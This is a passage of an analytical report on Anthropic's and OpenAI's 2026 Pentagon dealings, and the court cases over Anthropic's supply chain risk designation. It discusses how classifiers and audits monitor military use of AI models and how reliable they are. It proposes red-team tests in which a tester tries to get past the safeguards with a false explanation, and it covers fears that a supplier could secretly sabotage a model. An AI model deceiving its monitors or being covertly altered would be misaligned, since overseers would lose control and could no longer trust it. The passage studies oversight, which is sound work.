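| Claude Gov's risk scores | Suspicious prompts, if an official reads the scores | Everything, as far as Anthropic can tell |

When breaches are rare, even an accurate classifier will mostly flag legitimate requests. Suppose the Pentagon sends a million requests a day and 100 of them belong to a forbidden project. A classifier that catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 90 forbidden requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Reviewers would find about one forbidden request in every 112 flagged. If the classifier blocked requests instead of flagging them, it would stop about 10,000 legitimate ones a day, some of which might be urgent.

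The Pentagon dislikes this kind of error. A senior official complained that Claude might unexpectedly block certain applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A company that wants to keep such a customer has reason to make its classifiers more permissive, but more forbidden requests will then get through.

Mass surveillance should be easier to catch than a single improper search because it takes so many requests. If an agency asked for a million profiles and the classifier flagged only one in a thousand, reviewers would still receive 1,000 similar profiles of people in the same city. That gives OpenAI a good answer to the objection that any individual request can look harmless. But the answer holds only if OpenAI is allowed to keep records of requests and compare them over time, and its published contract terms don't make clear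 whether it is.

OpenAI defends itself by saying that it has several layers of protection, while other companies removed some safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. It says it would not remove "key technical safeguards" to make its models perform better on national security work. Its comparison with Anthropic is fair on monitoring, since OpenAI has at least some chance of noticing a breach. But Anthropic did not rely on its policy alone, because Claude Gov still has trained refusals.

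Amodei gave no test results for his 20%, which he called a "general sense", and he was writing about a rival that had just replaced his company. He later apologised for the memo, which several people broadly sympathetic to Anthropic had criticised, according to Fortune (2026). His technical objections are still sound, but they also apply to Claude. He preferred a contract that banned the disputed uses outright, but Anthropic would have found it very hard to tell whether the Pentagon was obeying it.

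Amodei's memo also describes a classifier that Palantir offered to both Anthropic and OpenAI to block certain uses. He wrote that Palantir seemed to think Anthropic needed something to placate unhappy employees. His account isn't evidence about OpenAI's own classifiers, and a person familiar with OpenAI's plans told The Decoder that the company was not working with Palantir on Pentagon projects.

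### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

A customer can also weaken technical safeguards by asking for a model that refuses less often. One of the contract documents that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models". It defined these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI denied ever agreeing to this. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be a Pentagon draft and that OpenAI had rejected the wording before signing. But The Intercept had asked the government only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the contract with the same number as the disputed document, P00003. This does not prove that OpenAI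 accepted the phrase, because the two sides may have used that number for more than one text.

The Justice Department, which represents the Pentagon in the lawsuit, changed its account twice. Its lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without giving a definite date. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, promised a full explanation of the mistake and then stopped replying.

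Another Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it would be true even if a superseded contract had contained the phrase. The lawyer's first answer may have been an honest mistake by someone who trusted the files, but the government has not produced the document that would settle the matter. OpenAI and the Pentagon agree that the wording was in a draft, and OpenAI attributes it to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon almost certainly asked for a model that rarely refuses.

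It is less certain what the Pentagon meant by the phrase. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks it probably refers to "little or no safeguards". But an army has good reason to want a model that refuses less often than the public version. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a military planner could hardly use a model that did the same.

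A low refusal rate is also weak evidence that a model enforces a red line. If officers send 10,000 requests and ten cross the line, a model that refuses exactly those ten has a refusal rate of 0.1%, and a model that refuses nothing has a rate of zero. The rates are almost the same, although only the first model enforces the limit. A better contract would set one target for refusing very little permitted work and another for refusing nearly all forbidden work, and would let both sides test for each.

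### How breaches come to light

A breach is easiest to detect when the customer asks permission first. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that in September 2025, contractors working with federal law enforcement wanted to use Claude for tasks that Anthropic's policy forbade, including surveillance of US citizens, and Anthropic refused to make an exception. The limit worked because the contractors asked first, but Anthropic had no comparable warning of anything Pentagon users did without asking.

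A company also soon hears when its safeguards are too strict, as Anthropic did after Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. The California court's order doesn't describe the refused prompts, but research on dangerous diseases can easily look like an attempt to make a biological weapon. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model suitable for the CDC's work, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

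The CDC had good reason to report a refusal that interfered with its work, but an agency has no such reason to report an answer it should not have received. Complaints from customers will therefore mostly push a company to loosen its safeguards.

A company that tries to find out more about a government operation can appear to object to it, as Anthropic did after the Maduro operation. Officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens through Palantir's software. At a regular meeting between the companies soon afterwards, an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive, according to Albergotti. The executive took this as a sign that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon.

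Anthropic called this account false. It said it had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Pentagon or with partners such as Palantir, apart from "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The court could not tell from the government's evidence whether the question concerned Claude's reliability, the morality of the operation or something else. Anthropic took no known action to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

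Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the operation crossed either of Anthropic's red lines. Even so, the Pentagon later cited the question as one of its reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk. A supplier that can't see how its model is being used can only find out by asking, and other suppliers may now be afraid to ask. A contract could reduce this problem by requiring regular reports on broad kinds of use, so that a question after an operation would not look like an accusation.

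The clearest case of a technology company acting on a reported breach involves Microsoft and the Israeli military. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the military's electronic spying agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, the company had said it had found no evidence in a review that Israel's defence ministry had broken those terms.

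Microsoft opened a new review with the help of outside lawyers. Because it had promised its customers privacy, it examined its own business records rather than the ministry's stored data. It found that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the press reports. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. He acknowledged that the Guardian had used information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

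This case shows anyone relying on OpenAI's cloud that hosting alone doesn't reveal a breach. Microsoft ran the servers and could switch off the services, but it did not learn about the recordings until journalists published the story. OpenAI's classifiers should help because they examine what users ask for, whereas Microsoft had promised not to look.

A company that acts on a breach may not stop the activity, either. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the August article and, according to its sources, planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its limit by ending its part in the surveillance, though it continued to sell other services to the Israeli military.

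Under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025, the Guardian and its partners reported, citing leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, that the contract forbids both companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if they decide that a use violates their terms of service. They also reported that a company that restricted access could face financial penalties and legal action.

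The report also quotes a finance ministry analysis which concluded that Israeli agencies may use any service in ways that Israeli law permits, as long as they do not infringe copyright or resell the technology. Google has said that Nimbus customers must follow its terms and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. The full contract is not public. If the reported terms are accurate, Nimbus works like an any-lawful-use clause and also takes away Google's contractual right to suspend service, even if Google discovers what Microsoft discovered.

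The Guardian's sources also said that Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and that its refusal to accept some of Israel's demands hurt its chances. They did not specify which demands, so their account does not establish that Microsoft gave up the contract to keep its right to suspend.

Journalists exposed the Israeli programme with help from people inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. US officials who reveal a classified programme to the press risk prison. Without such leaks, the public has to rely more on official assurances, which are not always true. In March 2013, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told the Senate that the National Security Agency did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. A few months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor at the agency, showed that it did. A former Pentagon official who worked on military AI asked The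 Intercept whether a one-star general could report misuse of OpenAI's systems without the secretary "moving them around".

### Evidence that a limit has held

If nobody outside the agency could have discovered a breach, the lack of known breaches is weak evidence that a limit has held. Publishing the contract would help, and Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could clarify its deal with the Pentagon only by doing so. Outsiders would still need to know whether the Pentagon did what it promised in the contract.

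For surveillance, the most useful evidence would be a complete list of the datasets officials had connected to the model and a request log that users could not edit. An auditor with a security clearance, from outside the unit using the model, could then check where each dataset came from and what legal authority the unit had for analysing it. The model cannot check this itself, for the reasons Amodei gave. A false entry about a dataset's origin would also be easier to investigate than a misleading prompt, because there should be a purchase record or court order to check it against.

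An auditor who only samples the log at random can miss many violations. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests contain no violations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. But with a million requests a day, there could still be nearly 1,000 violations daily. The auditor would do better to start with any large dataset about Americans and read the requests that used it.

For autonomous weapons, the auditor would need records of which system selected each target, who approved it and how long that person had to decide. Conversation logs would not be enough, because other software might have turned the model's suggestions into an attack without anyone's approval.

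The auditor should also test the safeguards. A tester with an ordinary user's account could try to build the forbidden profile of a city using invented people, first openly and then with a false explanation. The results would show how often the safeguards blocked or flagged the attempt and whether anyone followed up. OpenAI could run such tests on its own system. Anthropic would need the Pentagon's cooperation to run them on Claude Gov, but the Pentagon's inspector general could compare the monitor's risk scores with what users had asked.

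OpenAI has said it is "confident" that the Pentagon cannot use its models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or power autonomous weapons, but its announcement includes no detection rates or audit results to support this. A trusted auditor could keep the military details secret by publishing only the number of serious violations and how the Pentagon had dealt with them. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency similarly told Senator Wyden's office how many location searches it had made without revealing whom it was looking for.

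## Responding when a government threatens the company

Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so its limits depend mainly on the Pentagon agreeing to them. The Pentagon accepted them at first. It began using Claude Gov in March 2025 under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Pentagon did not object. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. A year after adopting Claude Gov, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

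### From the first demand to the ultimatum

The Pentagon changed its position in September 2025, when the two sides began discussing GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines.

Emil Michael met Anthropic's leaders on 4 December. From then until 4 March, he and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes some of the emails. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei repeated his red lines. Michael called the proposed guardrails "just not workable"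 and offered "one more chance to align on core principles".

Michael also wrote that the Pentagon makes "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons. He had a point, because a drone that guards a base can usually attack one too. But the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already treats some defensive systems separately.

Amodei objected to "all lawful uses" because US law permits some domestic surveillance. Michael asked him to trust the department and its principle. They could not agree, because trusting officials to obey the law did not address what the law already allowed them to do.

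The argument also took place in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Both negotiators complained by email about the "noise". On 15 February, Axios reported that the Pentagon was considering cutting Anthropic off. That night Amodei wrote to Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the legal drafting, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). The California court described the private exchanges as consistently respectful.

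Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said he would love to work with the company. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its restrictions.

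The Pentagon made another offer before the deadline. Amodei told Michael that the new draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". In public, Anthropic said the compromise came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", as quoted in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). Parameter, citing the Financial Times, reports that the talks collapsed when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to delete contract wording about analyzing bulk data. This fits the other accounts, in which purchased records were the last obstacle. On 26 February, Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the terms. Michael replied on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the US military.

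### The orders of 27 February and the "very close" email

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", and said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Civilian agencies moved quickly, with the Office of Personnel Management blocking Claude the same day and the National Nuclear Security Administration issuing stop-work orders.

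Michael completed a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he hoped it would work because he was running out of time. Later that day, Anthropic received notice of its designation.

On 5 March, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that negotiations had resumed, and Amodei described several days of "productive conversations". Fortune reported that Michael then posted that there was "no active" negotiation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei still believed they had been very close to a deal.

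Nobody has publicly established why the talks ended there. Amodei's leaked memo attacking OpenAI and the Pentagon appeared in the press on 4 March, and the leak may well have made an agreement impossible. But it can't have caused the designation, because Hegseth had signed that the day before.

The California court concluded that the government was negotiating a contract with Anthropic in private while punishing it in public. A more charitable explanation is that Michael wanted terms that would let Hegseth withdraw the designation. That would be a common way to bargain, but it would mean the Pentagon was using the designation as leverage, since new contract wording would not stop a supplier from secretly sabotaging its models.

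### Michael's memorandum and the claim about real-time approval

Michael's memorandum was the government's only analysis of the supposed risk. He wrote that Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an "unacceptable national security threat" during the talks. He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operations, and became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and when one of its leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

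The claim about approval is the most serious, because a commander can't wait for a company's permission during an attack. Michael gave no details of it in the memorandum. In a sworn declaration on 24 March, he based the claim on the 4 December meeting and on the real-time calls he said Anthropic had wanted for exceptions. Anthropic denies ever asking for any "sort of approval role in the Department's operational decision chain".

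Michael's complaint predates the lawsuit. Before the designation, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Amodei's answer to the hypersonic missile scenario had outraged Michael in December. The two men probably discussed exceptions, and Michael may sincerely have heard a demand for a phone call. He would have been right to reject that procedure.

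But offering to consider exceptions to a ban is different from demanding the right to approve operations, and the California court found no such demand in three months of emails and drafts.

Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He repeated this in a declaration on 17 March, but not in the one he signed a week later. The government's lawyers eventually said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. That is possible in principle, and Thayer thinks the court gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty created by a supplier that could do this. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether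 the company could be trusted.

Michael's risk assessment of Anthropic would have been more credible coming from an official who had no part in the contract negotiation and no stake in a rival. Michael wrote it after negotiating the contract and failing to persuade the company, and The Next Web reports that his financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, a competitor. The stock does not prove that he acted for profit, and his demands matched an order that Hegseth applied to every AI supplier.

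### What each threat would compel

The measures that Hegseth threatened or took differ greatly in what they would force Anthropic, and other companies, to do.

| Measure | What it would compel | What Anthropic would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | Nothing beyond an orderly handover | An agreement worth up to $200 million over two years |
| Supply chain risk designation | Contractors to keep Claude out of their defence work | Pentagon business, including sales through firms such as Palantir |
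| Ban on contractors' dealings | Military suppliers to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic | Potentially any customer that also sells to the armed forces |
| Defense Production Act order | Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits | The limits, though it would keep the revenue |

Ending the contract would have been the least disruptive way to solve the Pentagon's stated problem. The Pentagon can also normally negotiate the removal of a subcontractor or decline to give a company new work. Anthropic never disputed these powers.

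A designation reaches further because it covers the product's use in other companies' contracts. One of the two laws Hegseth used applies only to the Pentagon's sensitive systems. The other, according to Anthropic, could also start an interagency process that ends in exclusion from the whole federal government.

The ban on contractors' dealings was broader still. On a podcast quoted by Semafor, Michael later described a much narrower rule, under which Boeing could use Claude to build commercial jets but not fighter jets. He said he didn't trust what a model with Anthropic's "policy preferences" might produce. As worded, Hegseth's post would have barred Boeing from using Claude for either. Anthropic told customers the day of the post that Hegseth had no legal power to impose the wider ban, and the government's lawyers later conceded the point. But contractors reading the post that evening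 could not be sure, and several law firms warned clients that they might be safest reconsidering their relationship with Anthropic.

The Defense Production Act can instead force a company to sell. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other work. Wilfully refusing can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may generally reject such an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't normally supply the product, though the department can direct otherwise. Anthropic has never offered a model without a usage policy, so it could have argued that the policy was a regular term and that an unrestricted Claude was a product it did not sell.

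Even a successful order might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. An official can cancel a contractual limit with a signature, but Anthropic also trains some refusals into the model. Changing those would have meant training a new model, and the Pentagon would have depended on the skill and goodwill of engineers it was forcing to do the work. Hegseth never carried out this threat.

### Calling a supplier both dangerous and indispensable

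Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one labelled Anthropic a security risk and the other labelled Claude essential to national security. This slightly overstates the conflict, since a customer can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more worrying. Ma reports that Michael described a "whoa moment" of this kind, when Pentagon leaders realised how much they relied on Claude and what losing it would mean.

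Each claim undermines the remedy for the other. If Anthropic might poison its models, forcing the company to train one for the armed forces would be reckless, and if troops need Claude, ordering it out of their systems puts them at risk. A military that depends on a supplier it distrusts has good reason to bring in others and then stop using that supplier, a transition Amodei had offered to help with.

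The Pentagon kept using Claude while calling its maker, Anthropic, a threat. Axios reported in late March that the armed forces were using Claude extensively in the war with Iran. Some officials thought Anthropic was a big reason the United States was probably six to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defence.

The government's best reply is that removing Claude overnight would have been more dangerous than keeping it. The versions in service had passed the Pentagon's tests and could not change by themselves, so the danger lay in future versions. That is a reasonable defence of the six-month phase-out, but it also means there was no urgency, because the Pentagon decides whether to install a new version and could have declined.

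This inconsistency matters beyond one lawsuit because officials need companies and courts to believe them when they call a supplier a saboteur. The warning is less credible if they are still trying to sign a contract with that supplier.

### The choices open to Anthropic

Conceding would have done Anthropic the least harm in the short term. The company would have kept the contract and its influence inside the Pentagon, and it could have argued that a rival would take the work anyway. But every later customer would have learned that a three-day ultimatum could make Anthropic drop its red lines. It is also uncertain how much conceding would have protected the company. Hegseth implied in his ultimatum that agreement would end the matter, but his lawyers later argued that the risk of secret alteration existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights".

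Narrowing a limit makes sense when it bans uses it was never meant to cover. Anthropic cut a long list of restrictions to two, and it could have also exempted weapons that only shoot down missiles or drones. The danger is that a company agrees to one small change after another until no limits remain. Before accepting a change, it can pick a use the limit exists to prevent, such as profiling a city from purchased phone records, and check whether the new wording would still forbid it. By Amodei's account, the final draft failed that test.

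An orderly exit leaves both sides free to choose. The government gets a supplier whose terms it likes, troops don't lose a tool in the middle of an operation, and the company loses only the business. Amodei offered this repeatedly, but it works only if the government accepts. Trump and Hegseth turned the handover into a compulsory service period, backed by the threat of prosecution and followed by a ban.

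A company that refuses a government's demand and sues keeps its limit and may stop the punishment. Suing is expensive and uncertain, and it puts the company's private emails on the public record, but it can be fairly quick. Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction in California on 26 March. Its lawsuits did not ask a court to make the Pentagon buy Claude. That was wise, because a company that claims the right to refuse a customer should accept that the customer may leave.

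A company can combine these choices, as Anthropic did with the last three. Because it narrowed its limits and offered to leave before it refused, the Pentagon had a harder time arguing that only a designation would solve the problem.

### Rivals and their employees

Anthropic's competitors could have made its refusal a much bigger problem for the Pentagon. If none of them had accepted the terms Anthropic refused, Hegseth would have had no replacement. According to The Decoder, Altman called Michael on 25 February, the day after the ultimatum, and they had a rough framework within a day. That same week, Altman said publicly that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Some of the protections he negotiated may be real, but the timing meant Hegseth could carry out his threat knowing that a substitute was nearly ready.

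Many employees of the rival companies took Anthropic's side. By 27 February, more than 330 people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed an open letter saying that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies and was negotiating with their employers "to try to get them to agree to what Anthropic has refused" (Fortune, 2026). In March, OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. In California, 38 people working in AI told the court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

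The employees did not stop their companies from taking the business. OpenAI signed its deal on the day the letter was circulating, and Google reached a classified agreement in April. The employees' support may have had more effect in the days after OpenAI signed, when the company added the sentence about purchased data.

The technology industry also objected, with four trade associations filing a joint brief in the Washington case. Associations representing government contractors told the California court about "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said their members feared similar treatment. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and 149 former judges also supported Anthropic. By 22 April, nobody had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, though AFPI later did.

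### The costs and gains by December 2026

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". The original contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average. If "multiple" means at least two, the measures could cost Anthropic at least 20 times as much in 2026 as losing the contract.

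Anthropic made this forecast while seeking a court order, so it had reason to stress the danger. But there was some evidence of actual harm. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about working with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

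The forecast was never fully tested because the California injunction suspended most of the measures after about a month. The government cited reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June as proof that the company was unharmed, but the California court gave this little weight because the injunction was protecting Anthropic by then. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, describing the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm". MeriTalk reported that contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts.

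The dispute also hurt the Pentagon. On 5 March, its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Most of the classified work had moved elsewhere by September, so Claude could be replaced, but after about half a year of work during a war, the job still wasn't finished.

Meanwhile, other officials wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos. On 7 April, the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. It later gave government partners access and offered national security customers free help securing critical software. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. According to news reports cited by the California court, NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos.

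If those reports are right, the National Security Agency, one of the Pentagon's most secretive agencies, adopted a new Anthropic model within weeks of Hegseth declaring the company's products a danger. The government gave the California court no evidence to explain why those products would be safer for finding software flaws than for planning strikes. An official could argue that they are, but a cybersecurity agency would be a very attractive target for a saboteur.

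Cooperation on Mythos did not repair relations with the Pentagon. In early September, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The Washington appeals court upheld that designation later that month. Civilian agencies were friendlier, and in October the GSA expanded its agreement to buy Claude.

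The refusal also brought benefits that are harder to measure in money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in February that Amodei's stance had won support from his employees and could help recruit idealistic engineers before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic had many commercial customers, whereas a smaller company that depended on defence contracts might not have survived the same refusal.

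## Challenging government retaliation in court

Anthropic sued in two courts on the same day because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges under the second. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under the first law, along with the wider bans. In Washington, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation under the second. The orders don't conflict, since each deals with a different designation, and Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon work. But the judges drew opposite conclusions from the same negotiation, so other suppliers can't be sure what they risk by refusing a contract term.

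### The two supply chain laws

Congress wrote the first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, when it feared that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to the heads of federal agencies generally. Rulings by the US District Court for the Northern District of California and the D.C. Circuit set out the main terms of both laws.

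| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
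| Other safeguards | The secretary consults procurement officials and explains to Congress which milder measures he considered | The agency notifies the supplier and lets it respond first, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Reach of an exclusion | The Pentagon's national security systems and technology bought for them | The agency's technology contracts, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
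| Reviewing court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

The government has an easier case under section 4713. Its definition covers "any person," which includes a loyal American supplier, rather than "an adversary," which suggests an enemy. It also uses "manipulate," which can simply mean to control something, rather than "subvert," which implies undermining it. However, both definitions begin with sabotage and malice, and courts often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Read that way, "otherwise manipulate" would cover only conduct that resembles sabotage. If a court uses the dictionary meaning instead, the phrase could cover a company that openly designs its product to refuse certain tasks.

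### Judge Lin on free speech

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures while the case continued. On 27 August, she granted summary judgment, a final decision made without a trial when the important facts are undisputed. She reviewed President Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's post on X and the section 3252 designation.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect, but argued that the case was a contract dispute and involved no speech. Lin answered that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern, as the Supreme Court has recognised, and that Anthropic's explanations of its red lines did so.

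She found the motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his risk memorandum, Michael had cited the company's behaviour in the press as a reason to distrust it.

The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the government acted against it only after it rejected the contract term. That is a good argument, because the refusal was what had changed. Lin replied that the Pentagon had trusted Anthropic while the same restrictions were in force. She also relied on the government lawyers' later argument that the risk of secret tampering existed whatever the contract said.

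The lawyers' argument supports her conclusion less strongly, because what they said months later is poor evidence of what Hegseth would have done in February.

Governments can penalise the speech of their employees and contractors more freely than the speech of the general public. Courts weigh the speaker's rights against the government's needs as an employer or customer, under a test named after the 1968 case *Pickering v. Board of Education*. Lin held that this test did not apply, because a customer can end a contract but can't forbid other companies from dealing with its former supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won under the test anyway. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had declined to say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

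Hostile remarks by officials do not always prove retaliation. Lin distinguished Anthropic's case from a 2026 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, upheld an order by Trump despite the hostile talking points that accompanied it. That order had legitimate security grounds and contained no retaliatory language, whereas the orders in Anthropic's case were themselves hostile.

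### Judge Lin on fair procedure and legal authority

The Fifth Amendment requires due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a legal right. Lin found that Anthropic had both suffered damage to its reputation and lost its right to compete for federal work. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision, issued nine days earlier, about the Pentagon's listing of the technology company Hesai as a "Chinese military company". The court held that the Pentagon had to give Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before listing it, unless the Pentagon could show a particular need for urgency. Lin saw no principled reason to give Anthropic less protection.

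Notice might have made a practical difference, because Anthropic could have immediately answered the main fear in Michael's memorandum by explaining that it had no access to deployed models.

The easiest issue of legal authority was Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. She declined because he had issued it in unqualified terms, with immediate effect, and had never withdrawn it.

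The designation itself failed because section 3252 deals with what Lin called "covert acts or hacks", and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He sent congressional committees six identical letters that did not discuss milder measures. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but he did not say that anyone had amended the regulations.

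The government had a fair point that a milder measure, ending its own contract with Anthropic, would not remove Claude from other contractors' products. Lin answered that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules also restrict subcontractors. Her example does not fully solve the problem, because the rule she cited mainly concerns companies that the government has suspended, barred or proposed to bar, and it exempts off-the-shelf commercial products.

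Lin also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", a legal ground for rejecting government decisions that lack a reasoned basis. Michael produced his analysis one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government cited *Biden v. Texas*, in which the Supreme Court accepted a decision even though officials had known what outcome they wanted, but those officials had spent six weeks reconsidering the question. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, partly because of Michael's hasty analysis and the government's shifting explanations during the lawsuit.

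### The claims Anthropic lost in California

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had no power under any statute or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. She did so because Anthropic had cited procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional authority. Her ruling therefore stops agencies from carrying out a retaliatory order but does not decide whether a president could give a similar order for a legitimate reason.

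The company also lost against bodies that had taken no part, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board. A separate claim, under a law that limits the sanctions agencies may impose, failed against five more: the health, commerce and veterans departments, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It failed because, although these five had taken steps to comply with Trump's order, the record did not show that they had made final decisions. The claim succeeded against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department.

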